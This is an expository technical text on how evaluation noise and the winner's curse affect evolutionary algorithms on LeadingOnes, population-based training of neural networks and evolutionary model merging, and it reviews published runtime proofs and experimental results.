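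LeadingOnes is a test problem that counts the ones before the first zero. The string 11011111 has a value of 2 because its third bit is zero and the ones after it don't count. To improve, the algorithm must flip the first zero and keep all the ones before it, which takes about a few times n iterations. Without noise, the (1+1) algorithm needs about 0.86n² iterations to reach the string of all ones.

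In the one-bit noise model, each evaluation has probability q of flipping one random bit before scoring the string, without changing the stored copy. In the bitwise model, the noise flips each bit independently with probability q/n, so it also flips q bits on average. If a string has k leading ones, flipping any of those k bits lowers its LeadingOnes score, often by a lot, and only flipping the first zero can raise it. Near the optimum, scores that are too low are therefore almost n times as common as scores that are too high, whereas in the normal model both errors are equally likely.

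Most theorists have assumed that the algorithm scores the parent afresh in every iteration before comparing it with the child, so that a single wrong score can't do lasting damage. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, determined how much noise this version tolerates. If noise disturbs an evaluation with probability p, up to one half, the expected time is

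Θ(n²) · exp(Θ(min(pn², n))),

where Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The time stays polynomial in n only while p is at most of the order of (log n)/n². For strings of 100 bits, that is about one disturbed evaluation in 2,000, give or take a constant factor.

A run without noise takes about n² iterations. The probability that no evaluation in a stretch of that length is noisy is roughly exp(−pn²), so waiting for a noise-free stretch takes about n²·exp(pn²) iterations, which explains the upper bound.

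A rough comparison of gains and losses shows why the algorithm tolerates so little noise. Near the end of a run, it gains a bit or two every few n iterations, or about 1/n bits per iteration. With probability of about p, noise cuts the parent's score to a random lower value. If the child in that iteration has also lost some of its leading ones, it has about an even chance of matching the lowered score, and the search then loses a sizeable fraction of its n leading ones. The expected loss is on the order of pn bits per iteration, which equals the gain when p is about 1/n². The search may recover some of the loss quickly, because the ones behind the damaged bit are still there, but later mutations can now change them without affecting the score.

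Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed the version that scores each string once and keeps that score until a child replaces the parent. They first let mutation flip exactly one random bit. Under one-bit noise with any q below 1, the algorithm then finds the optimum and scores it correctly in an expected number of iterations of at most

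(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q)).

This is about 1.4n² for q = 0.1 and about 6n² for q = 0.5, when noise disturbs half of all evaluations. According to Sudholt's bound, an algorithm that re-evaluates its parent needs exponential time at that second noise level.

### Why the kept score does little harm

The proof tracks whether the parent's stored score is correct, too high or too low. In each iteration, a correct score becomes too high with probability at most q/n, because the noise must flip one particular zero in the child. It becomes too low with probability at most q/n as well, because mutation must first find an improvement, which has probability 1/n, and noise must then hide it.

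An inflated score is also easy to correct. Under one-bit noise, it is the true score of a string that differs from the parent in a single bit. Mutation flips that bit with probability 1/n, and if noise doesn't affect the evaluation, the child matches the stored score and replaces the parent. A correct score replaces one that is too low with at least the same probability, (1 − q)/n. A wrong score therefore lasts at most n/(1 − q) iterations on average. Since wrong scores arise with probability at most 2q/n, they add at most 2q/(1 − q) iterations for every iteration that starts with a correct score. The algorithm needs at most n improvements, each taking at most n/(1 − q) such iterations on average, which gives the main term of the bound.

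Re-evaluation quickly removes lucky scores, but there are few of them on LeadingOnes. The parent's new score in each iteration may also be too low, and a worse child could then replace it. Near the optimum, almost any mutation of a leading bit creates a worse child.

For bitwise noise and the usual mutation, Antipov and Doerr proved that the time stays proportional to n² if the noise is sufficiently weaker than the mutation. Otherwise, noise could inflate the score faster than mutation could add the missing ones to the string. Their conditions allow up to about 0.39 noisy flips per evaluation when mutation flips 1.4 bits on average. They expect this limit to be too strict, and their experiments support that.

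The experiments used strings of n = 8 to 512 bits, with 128 runs of each version per setting and a limit of 100n² iterations per run. With an average of 1/n noisy flips per evaluation, the version that kept its scores was as fast as without noise. The version with re-evaluation never found the optimum at 512 bits, where this noise disturbs only about one evaluation in 500, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum value. With an average of one noisy flip per evaluation, which disturbs about 63% of evaluations, the best strings found with re-evaluation at 512 bits averaged less than 10% of the maximum. The version that kept its scores still reached the optimum within the limit in every run but one. Re-evaluation uses two evaluations per iteration, so the gap would be wider if both versions had the same number of evaluations.

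The one failure, on a string of 256 bits, was a severe case of the winner's curse. The parent's score counted three zeros as ones, so a child's true fitness could match that score only if all three bits were corrected. The probability of this is of the order of 1/n³, or one in 17 million. When Antipov and Doerr let the run continue past the iteration limit, it found the optimum after 9.1 million iterations, about 1.4 times that limit.

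### Repeated scores, averages and copies

In these theorems, re-evaluation means replacing the parent's old score with a single new one. The algorithm never averages the two, so the parent's score is as noisy after a thousand evaluations as after the first. In the budget example, by contrast, the repeats reduced the error. Sudholt cites other analyses showing that averaging enough samples can essentially eliminate the effect of noise. Antipov and Doerr's result is therefore evidence against rescoring the parent with a single new evaluation, but much weaker evidence about averaging.

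Averaging removes only errors that cancel out. Jin and Branke make this point about approximate models of fitness, whose errors are systematic and don't change when the model is queried again. Very strong noise on LeadingOnes has a similar effect. Suppose one-bit noise disturbs every evaluation. The string of all ones then has an average score of (n − 1)/2, and the string whose only zero is its last bit averages 1/n more, because one of the n possible flips turns it into the optimum. Even a perfectly accurate average would favour the wrong string. Sudholt describes a proven case with bitwise noise where, for this reason, taking more samples turns a polynomial running time into an exponential one.

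Creating more children per iteration also protects a search that re-evaluates its parent. Sudholt showed that with λ children, where λ is at least 3.42 log n and at most proportional to n, the expected time on LeadingOnes falls to O(n²·exp(O(pn/λ))), so p can be far larger than (log n)/n² before the time rises sharply. About 37% of the children are exact copies of the parent. With 20 children there are about seven copies, and even if noise disturbs half of all evaluations, the chance that it disturbs all seven is below 1%. Otherwise, at least one copy gets a correct score and preserves the parent's progress. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, proved a similar result for OneMax, a problem that counts all the ones in a string. With a number of children that grows only with log n, a constant probability of noise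 slows the search by at most a constant factor.

Taking the best of several scores for the same string works on LeadingOnes because nearly all the errors lower the score. Training noise can raise a score as easily as lower it, so taking the best score selects the luckiest run. This happened in the *BRP-NAS* experiments, where aging evolution repeatedly trained the same architectures.

### How this fits with the benefit of aging

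Aging evolution did better by discarding old scores and the (1+1) algorithm does better by keeping them, but both results can hold because the noise is different. Antipov and Doerr are optimistic that their result extends to other problems, since their explanation doesn't depend on the details of LeadingOnes. But the explanation requires a wrongly high score to be the true score of some nearby candidate, which noise added to the score itself doesn't guarantee. In the bit-string simulations by Real and colleagues, the noise on a string of 1,000 bits had a standard deviation equal to ten bits. A parent whose score is too high by two standard deviations would need 20 more correct bits to match it. While the parent keeps that score, a child with one more correct bit has a 2.9% chance of replacing it and a child with one fewer has a 1.8% chance, so nearly every improvement is lost.

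Sudholt describes a case in which keeping the first score works very badly. An ant colony algorithm, which reinforces the best routes found so far, searched for the shortest path through a network with random traffic delays. A route with variable delays will occasionally have a very fast trip, and an algorithm that stores only that trip's time will keep ranking the route above one that is faster on average. The algorithm therefore favoured risky routes and could take exponential time to find the best one. Later work showed that re-evaluating the best path in each iteration avoids the problem.

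Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, study additive noise in a model proposed by Esteban Real, first author on the aging paper. The algorithm keeps a population of μ candidates. At each step it creates one child from a random parent, then removes the candidate with the lowest score. The child's true quality is its parent's plus a normally distributed change with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so most mutations lower quality. Its score is its true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the algorithm never measures it again.

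Real found in simulations that progress was fastest at an intermediate population size, which depended on δ and σ, and Lengler and Ravi confirmed this in their own experiments. Lengler and Ravi's proofs cover only exact scores. With exact scores, a single candidate improves by φ(δ) − δ·(1 − Φ(δ)) per step on average, or 0.083 for δ = 1, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. A population of μ progresses at roughly (log μ)/μ times that rate as long as μ is below e^δ, and larger populations are slower still. Since a larger population only slows the search when scores are exact, its advantage in the noisy simulations must come from dealing with noise. This suggests that a single parent with a permanent score is a poor choice under additive noise, although the study doesn't test re-evaluation or aging.

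Discarding the parent can also help when measuring it again would be useless. *Frozen noise* is an error that stays the same every time a candidate is evaluated, much as an architecture may happen to suit a fixed set of validation images. *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* (2025) analyses OneMax with such errors, which create false peaks. It compares two algorithms that produce λ children per generation. One keeps the parent if no child is at least as good, while the other always discards the parent and continues from the best child. For certain parameters, the algorithm that discards the parent almost certainly reaches its target in a number of evaluations proportional to n ln n, while the other almost certainly needs more than the order of n². For most reasonable settings, the advantage is at most a factor of order n ln n. This is a closer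 theoretical parallel to aging than LeadingOnes is, because the search escapes an inflated score by dropping the candidate that has it.

The measures of success also differ. Runtime proofs concern how long a search takes to reach a known best string, so a wrong score matters only if it delays the search. In architecture search, nobody knows the best design, the budget usually runs out long before the search could find it, and someone must choose a winner from noisy scores. A search that keeps its first scores can therefore work well on LeadingOnes but still return a candidate whose score is too high when a fixed budget runs out.

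## Population-based training: copying lucky models

Population-based training adjusts hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, while the networks that use them are still training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They tested it mostly on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Unlike aging evolution, population-based training copies a parent's trained weights, so a child keeps whatever its parent gained from a lucky training run.

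### The algorithm

A candidate here is a partly trained network together with its current hyperparameters. The reinforcement learning experiments used populations of 10 to 80 agents, with randomly drawn hyperparameters at the start. The agents train in parallel, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. The agent trains by gradient descent for a set period, between one million and ten million steps in its environment.
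2. The program measures its fitness, which is the average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. The program compares this fitness with that of other agents. If the agent is doing poorly, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
4. The program perturbs the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. It scores the altered agent again, and training continues.

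At the end, the program returns the network with the highest fitness. The search takes about as long as a single training run, because all the networks train at once. The winner's history also contains a schedule for changing the hyperparameters during training, which a search over fixed settings can't produce.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with random search, which trains the same number of agents with fixed, randomly drawn hyperparameters and picks the best. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance with population-based training and 93% with random search. With ten agents, population-based training scored below random search on two of four Atari games. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weaker results of small populations to greedy copying, which leaves them with too little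 diversity.

### What a copy inherits

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to training noise because an agent generates its own training data. An agent that happens to find a reward early will practise near that reward and learn from better data than an agent that missed it.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) measured this seed variance in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained a language model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning, in eight independent runs that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out puzzles late in training, the eight runs averaged 75.4%, the run with the best validation accuracy averaged 78.0%, and the run with the worst averaged 73.0%. The held-out puzzles did not affect the ranking, so the top run's lead of 2.6 points over the average is a fair estimate of a real advantage.

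Copying an agent's weights passes on any advantage it gained through lucky exploration. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as one of the method's benefits, because one agent's discovery can help the whole population. A lucky evaluation doesn't carry over in the same way. If an agent scores well because its ten episodes were easy, its copy will play new episodes and should score lower.

This separation is less clean when the fitness comes from a fixed selection set. A network that happens to suit those items passes its advantage to its copies, which have the same weights and are scored on the same items. In the translation experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, 32 networks trained for 400,000 steps and could be copied every 2,000 steps, so the search used the same selection set up to 6,400 times. Population-based training raised the translation score by 0.52 points on that set and by 0.35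 on the test set. Some fitting to the selection set could explain the smaller gain on the test set, but the two sets also differ in difficulty, and a single comparison can't separate these causes.

The hyperparameters receive credit for training luck and evaluation luck alike. Suppose that 20 networks start level and train for one period. Differences in hyperparameters change their results with a standard deviation of 1 point, training luck adds a standard deviation of 2, and evaluation noise adds 1. If these are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 1), or 2.45 points, and the top network leads the average by 1.87 × 2.45, or 4.6 points. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance:

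| Source of the lead | Points | Does the copied network keep it? | Does a new run with the same hyperparameters keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Training luck | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Evaluation luck | 0.8 | No | No |

Someone who uses the network itself keeps five sixths of the lead, but someone who reuses only its hyperparameters keeps one sixth. A schedule is a sequence of many such choices, so it may look excellent in the run that produced it yet work no better than an ordinary schedule when training starts from a new seed.

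### How one inflated evaluation spreads

Truncation selection replaces the agents at the bottom of the ranking with copies of those at the top. In a simple example with ten agents, the two lowest scorers in each round each copy one of the two highest scorers, chosen at random. Nine agents have a true quality of 100, and agent A has 98. Evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 2. In this example, training and perturbation change nothing between rounds, which isolates the effect of the noise.

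A has about a 4% chance of reaching the top two in a given round. When it does, a copy of A replaces, on average, one of the two lowest scorers. The population then typically has two agents of quality 98 and eight of quality 100. Copying A has lowered the average true quality, even though A appears in the log among the best agents.

In the next round, the program scores every agent again. A and its copy each have a 47% chance of landing in the bottom two and less than a 5% chance of reaching the top two. On average, the number of agents with A's weights falls from 2 to about 1.15. Rescoring therefore quickly removes most of the damage when A is worse by a full standard deviation of the noise.

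If A is exactly as good as the others, selection doesn't tend to remove its copies. All ten agents start with the same 10% chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. Once A has a copy, the chance that the whole population will descend from one of the two is 20%. One lucky evaluation has doubled the chance that A's hyperparameters will appear in the final schedule, even though they were no better than any other agent's.

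### When to copy

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three rules for deciding which networks to overwrite. The last column below gives the share of networks each rule would overwrite per round if scores differed only by luck.

| Rule | The program overwrites a network if | Share overwritten by luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tournament | a randomly drawn opponent scores higher | 50% |
| Truncation | its score is in the lowest 20% | 20% |
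| t-test | a randomly drawn opponent scores higher and the lead is statistically significant | 2.5% |

The figure for the t-test assumes the usual 5% significance level. With ten episodes per agent, a lead must then be at least 0.94 times the standard deviation of a single episode's reward to trigger a copy. This threshold blocks most lucky copies, but 40 equally good agents would still make about 100 of them in 100 rounds. It also blocks copies of agents that are truly better by a smaller amount. In experiments with image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues found that truncation did slightly better than the tournament, but they did not report a similar comparison with the t-test.

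*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that still uses tournaments. Each network trains for a short period, then competes once against an opponent from a recent generation. Using only recent opponents ensures that the two networks have had similar amounts of training, even if the machines run at different speeds.

Another safeguard is a fixed margin. In 2018, DeepMind researchers trained a population of 24 agents on 30 tasks at once, and copied one agent over another only if its average score was more than 5 percentage points higher. They computed this average after 5,000 episodes in total. If single episodes varied with a standard deviation of 50 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 1 point, and noise would almost never produce a 5-point lead. However, the rule also ignores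 real leads of less than 5 points. The researchers also did not copy any agents during the first 20 million frames, a burn-in period meant to stabilise the search and preserve diversity.

Xu and colleagues adopted stricter rules because their selection sets were small and their scores noisy. For the logic puzzles, the selection set had 229 items, so an accuracy of 76% has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The networks all answer the same puzzles, so some of this error cancels when the program compares them. Under the stricter rules, the program can change only networks in the bottom quarter. If one trails the best network by more than a first threshold, the program perturbs its hyperparameters but keeps its weights. It overwrites the weights only if the gap exceeds a second, larger threshold.

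The program can also copy from up to ten earlier checkpoints whose recorded scores match or beat the best current network's. This works against the design's other features because the program never updates those scores. A checkpoint that was lucky on the selection set can therefore remain available as a parent, as a high scorer can in evolution without aging.

### Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters

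Jaderberg and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on four DeepMind Lab levels, with 20 agents. One variant copied and perturbed hyperparameters but never copied weights. Another copied weights and left each agent's hyperparameters unchanged.

| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
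| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe with colours | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goals | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters beat random search on all four levels. The average ratio to random search's score across levels was 1.22 for copying both, 1.05 for copying only weights and 0.77 for copying only hyperparameters. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the results on single levels are weak evidence.

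Misplaced credit could explain the poor results from copying hyperparameters alone. An agent may adopt settings that looked good because another agent was lucky, without receiving the weights that luck produced. The settings may also suit a well-trained agent but not one that has learned less. An agent that copies only weights may receive good ones and then damage them by training with its old, badly chosen learning rate.

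### Short-sighted selection

Population-based training can also select the wrong networks when every score is exact. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's accuracy immediately, because smaller steps let it settle into a nearby solution, but a higher rate may lead to a better solution much later. A program that compares networks after a short period will therefore favour low rates too early. Scoring the networks on more items would reduce noise but would not correct this error, because the low-rate networks really are more accurate at that point. The program would need to wait longer before comparing networks or forecast their later performance.

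Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the harm to accuracy on ImageNet in five experiments of 50 networks each. The schedules found by ordinary population-based training averaged 71.7% test accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Ordinary population-based training began cutting the learning rate almost immediately.

Their alternative, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into several subpopulations. One selects for current accuracy, as before. The others select for how fast their networks would improve under the hyperparameters of the next subpopulation. Separate workers called evaluators measure this by continuing to train a copy of a network with those hyperparameters and recording its accuracy along the way. The program compares two networks' improvement only from a point where they performed about equally well.

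The evaluators also decide when trained weights move from one subpopulation to the next. An evaluator's network must reach a higher best score than the network it would replace, and its training curve must be higher at significantly more points (p < 0.01). If the two curves overlap at 12 points, for example, its curve must be higher at 11 or more of them. This prevents a momentary peak from triggering a copy. It protects less against a lucky run or an unrepresentative selection set, because all the points on a curve come from one training run and the same 10,000 images.

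FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. The evaluators took up 18 of the 50 workers. They give each network a second trial, much as re-evaluation does, but they measure its prospects over a longer period.

### Selecting at four frequencies

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, wait for long-term results instead of predicting them. Their method, MF-PBT, splits 32 agents into four subpopulations of eight. Selection happens every million steps in the fastest subpopulation and every 10, 25 and 50 million steps in the others. In a run of one billion steps, the fastest goes through 1,000 rounds of selection and the slowest only 20.

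At each selection, the program replaces the two worst agents in a subpopulation with perturbed copies of the two best. It may also replace the next two worst with better agents from other subpopulations. If such an agent comes from a slower subpopulation, the program copies its weights and hyperparameters. If it comes from a faster one, the program copies only the weights and takes the hyperparameters from the best local agent. This lets the slower subpopulation use a faster agent's weights without adopting a learning rate that may have fallen too early.

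Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method in Brax, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simple bodies. They tuned the learning rate and a setting that rewards varied behaviour. Each fitness score was the average reward over 512 episodes, and they repeated each experiment with seven seeds. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that one very lucky or unlucky seed has less influence. Population-based training here means the ordinary method with selection after every million steps.

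| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based training, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population-based training, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
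| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training was ahead of random search on three of the five tasks and nearly level on a fourth. After one billion steps, it was behind random search on four. On Walker2D, it gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. MF-PBT had the highest score on every task at both times.

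Evaluation noise can explain little of this. Averaging 512 episodes reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.044 times that of a single episode, so even if all 32 agents were equally good, the best score would be too high by only about 0.09 single-episode standard deviations. The same calculation gives 0.68 for the DeepMind Lab experiments, which used ten episodes and 40 agents. The agents in Brax failed to improve because selection was too frequent, even though the scores it used were accurate.

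Doulazmi and colleagues call one form of this failure hyperparameter collapse. Agents with low learning rates win the early comparisons, their copies start from those low rates, and the population can no longer leave the solution it has found. In one Humanoid run, the ordinary method stopped improving after 340 million steps. Such runs can get stuck in solutions like running on one leg, where any change of gait at first lowers the reward.

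No single selection frequency worked best on every task. Among ordinary populations of 32 agents, selecting every 50 million steps was best on Humanoid and every 25 million on HalfCheetah. MF-PBT matched or beat each of these at the end of training. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) found similar differences with only eight networks. Several methods did best on Humanoid with 10% or 33% of the training budget between selections, but on Hopper with 1% or 3.3%. The paper's own method starts with a short period between selections and doubles it at each restart, which happens when progress stalls. Keeping the period constant reduced the method's performance substantially.

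### Gains from copying without tuning

To isolate the effect of seed variance, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same default hyperparameters and kept them fixed. The agents could still copy each other's weights. The baseline trained 32 agents independently and took the best score at each point, so it also benefited from the luckiest of 32 seeds.

The paper reports learning curves but no final scores. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, ordinary population-based training with fixed hyperparameters did better than the independent agents. It did worse on both tasks when it also tuned hyperparameters, which Doulazmi and colleagues take as evidence of hyperparameter collapse. In other cases, the ordinary method fell behind the independent agents even with fixed hyperparameters. MF-PBT improved performance significantly without any tuning. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a non-negligible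 share of the gains from population-based methods comes from exploiting lucky exploration, and they call for a fuller study of where the gains come from.

Since hyperparameters could not collapse in this experiment, the paper attributes the failures to diversity collapse. Each round of copying removes some independently trained agents, and eventually all the survivors are variations on one solution. If that solution is a local optimum, there may be no other agent left to restart from.

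Copying reduces diversity even when selection is pure chance. With 32 agents, each round replaces eight with copies of eight others. After one round, the probability that two randomly drawn agents are an original and its copy is 8/496, or 1 in 62. A standard approximation from population genetics then gives 2 × 62 × (1 − 1/32), or about 120 rounds, until all the agents descend from a single founder. With selection every million steps, that takes about 120 million steps of a one-billion-step run. With selection every 50 million steps, there are only 20 rounds, and about five founders would still have descendants at the end. Real differences in quality speed up the loss of diversity.

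Jaderberg and colleagues found that all the final networks in two of their experiments descended from one initial network. This alone is not evidence that the ancestor was better than the rest, because the calculation shows that, after enough rounds, a population of equally good networks would also all descend from one ancestor.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models. In one condition, eight networks could copy each other's weights, but all kept the same hyperparameters. They compared this population with eight independent runs, once with well-tuned hyperparameters and once with poor ones. All figures are held-out accuracies on logic puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training.

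| Starting hyperparameters | Method | Average of all eight | Network with the best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Well tuned | Copying and tuning | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Poor | Copying and tuning | 76.4% | 76.7% |

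With well-tuned hyperparameters, copying raised the average by more than two points, bringing the whole population up to the level of a lucky run. But for someone who needs only one network, training eight independently and taking the one with the best validation accuracy worked just as well.

With poor hyperparameters, the independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated. Copying prevented most of this decline, because the program could keep replacing failing networks with ones that were still doing well. Picking the best of eight finished runs can't avoid the decline if all eight have deteriorated. Tuning then added about six more points. Each condition had only one population. Its members agreed closely, but they are related by copying, so their agreement doesn't show that another population would give the same result.

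### Rerunning what the search found

If a schedule succeeded mostly because of lucky training, it should do worse when someone uses it to train a new network. The system by Li and colleagues can do such reruns, repeating the winner's sequence of hyperparameters without the rest of the population. This feature is meant to retrain a model on slightly different data with less compute, which works only if the schedule itself caused the winner's success.

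Dalibard and Jaderberg ran this test on ImageNet. They traced the schedule behind the best validation score in each experiment and used it to train a new network from scratch. For ordinary population-based training, average test accuracy rose from 70.9% with the original networks to 71.7% with the new ones. For FIRE PBT with 50 workers, it rose from 76.1% to 76.5%, and in two smaller versions it fell by about 0.1 points. The new networks also trained on the 10,000 images that the search had withheld, less than 1% of the total, so the comparison slightly favours them. Even so, the results show little sign that these schedules depended on lucky seeds.

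That result covers one hyperparameter in a setting where, as Dalibard and Jaderberg note, learning is very stable. They did not rerun the schedules for their reinforcement learning agents, whose training is more random and should be more affected by misplaced credit.

Xu and colleagues ran a related test with reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks that included mathematics, science questions and programming. They combined the population's final hyperparameters into one fixed setting, using medians and majority votes, and trained eight new networks from the original model. These did better than networks trained with the initial hyperparameters, so some of the benefit of the search carried over to new seeds, but they did worse than the population itself.

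The remaining gap can't be attributed entirely to luck in the original networks, because the new runs kept their hyperparameters fixed, whereas the population changed them during training. Settings that suit the end of training may be wrong for the beginning. Replaying the full schedule on several new seeds would separate the value of the schedule from the benefit of copying weights.

Luck with seeds can also affect the choice of search method. Chebykin and colleagues guarded against this by using different seeds for their main experiments than for testing their method's components and default settings. They did not separate seeds this way when tuning competing methods. For each task, they tried four selection periods and reported the best result. Even if the period made no difference, picking the best of four averages over eight runs would inflate the result by 1.03/√8, or 0.36 times the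 standard deviation between runs. One competitor scored higher than their method after this tuning, but the difference was not statistically significant, and part of it may be the winner's curse.

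## Evolutionary model merging: choosing among many merged checkpoints

Model merging combines the weights of networks that have finished training, whereas population-based training copies the weights of networks that are still learning. If several models have been fine-tuned from the same base for different purposes, such as Japanese and mathematics, a computer can merge their weights within minutes and without further training. The result depends on how much of each model goes into the mix. No formula gives the best proportions, so practitioners used to try mixtures by hand. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, automated this trial and error with an evolutionary algorithm.

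### Mixing weights and stacking layers

The simplest merge of two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ is the average λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1. Most newer recipes work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of fine-tuned model k gives a task vector τₖ, and the merged model is

θ = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Changes from different models can interfere with each other, so Akiba and colleagues chose a recipe that drops a random share of each model's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. For each weight, the recipe then finds the dominant direction of change and averages only the changes in that direction. The mixing coefficient and the share of changes kept are set separately for each source model.

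Akiba and colleagues merged one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Six numbers specified each candidate merge. CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a normal distribution, proposed 1,000 merges in generations of nine. The merge with the highest fitness became the final model.

The data came from the GSM8K test set, which contains 1,319 school mathematics problems. The first 250 already had a standard Japanese translation, which served as the final test. Akiba and colleagues translated the other 1,069 and used accuracy on them as the fitness. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The larger GSM8K training set was unsuitable for scoring merges because the mathematics models had already been trained on it.

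A second kind of search changed the order of the layers without changing their weights. It put the 64 layers of two models in sequence, repeated the sequence three times, and evolved 192 switches that each included or skipped one layer. It also evolved up to 4,096 scaling factors, because a layer works badly when its input comes from a layer it wasn't trained to follow. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, scored them on batches of 200 problems, and used another 200 to decide which snapshot of the search to keep.

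On the final test, the three source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. The merge of weights scored 52.0%, the merge of layers 36.4%, and a combination of both methods 55.2%. A merge of the same three models with standard settings and no search scored 35.2%. With 250 problems the standard error is about 3 points, so the search over weights produced a large real gain. Akiba and colleagues don't give the winner's fitness alongside its test accuracy in their main results, so those results don't show how much the fitness overstated the accuracy.

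The combined method's lead of eight problems is less certain. It would be at least two standard errors only if the two models disagreed on 16 problems or fewer. Akiba and colleagues also tried all the pairings and orders of source models for the layer search and reported the best scores, but they did not state whether they chose the best by fitness or by final test score. If they used the test score, the winner's curse biases those results upward too. The best of six equally good merges would score about 4 points too high if their errors were independent. The orders are not equally good, though, since with two larger source models one order scored 23.2% and the other 12.8%.

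### The same answers every time

Merging involves no training run, so a candidate has no training noise in the usual sense. Randomly dropping changes can make one recipe produce slightly different models, but a user who keeps the merged model also keeps the effect of that draw, so the noise that matters comes from the test.

Akiba and colleagues had each model give its single most likely answer, which is the same every time. Rescoring a merge on the same problems would therefore give the same result, as with the frozen noise on bit strings, so detecting a merge that scored well by luck requires testing it on new problems.

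If a model samples its answers at random, repeats help up to a point. Let pᵢ be the chance that it solves problem i. With n problems and k sampled answers to each, the variance of its accuracy is

[Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/k] / n.

Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the second term. Suppose pᵢ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 250 problems, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with one answer per problem and 2.0 with ten, and it stays above 1.8 however many answers are sampled.

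### Why similar merges share their errors

Suppose 1,000 merges all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a search scores each on the same 250 problems. Each score has a standard error of √(0.25/250), or 3.2 points. The expected maximum of 1,000 independent normal draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so if the errors were independent, the best merge would score about 10 points above its true accuracy.

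The errors are correlated because all the merges answer the same problems, many in nearly the same way, so problems that happen to be easy for one merge are also easy for similar merges. If the errors of any two merges have correlation ρ, each error has a shared part with standard deviation e√ρ and an individual part with standard deviation e√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every score equally and averages zero, so it neither changes the ranking nor inflates the best score on average. With ρ = 0.9, the individual part has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the best of 1,000 merges would look only about 3 points too good on average.

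The shared part still affects the reported score. Its standard deviation is 3.0 points, so the winner's score could be 6 points too high in one search and about right in another. It would be too low in roughly one search in seven.

The value of 0.9 is an assumption, but anyone who keeps the answers can measure the correlation. Take two merges with the same accuracy p, and let d be the share of problems that exactly one of them solves. If a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, the difference between their results has variance d. It also has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so

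ρ = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)).

At 50% accuracy, two merges with a correlation of 0.9 disagree on one problem in 20. Merges whose coefficients differ by a few hundredths may well disagree less often, while merges dominated by different source models will disagree far more often.

With the 1,069 problems that Akiba and colleagues used, the same calculation gives about 5 points for independent errors and 1.6 points for a correlation of 0.9. The layer search chose among up to 100 snapshots using only 200 problems, which gives about 9 and 3 points, respectively. Both calculations treat the candidates as equally good and drawn in advance. But CMA-ES samples each generation near the previous winners, so it can also adapt to its selection set.

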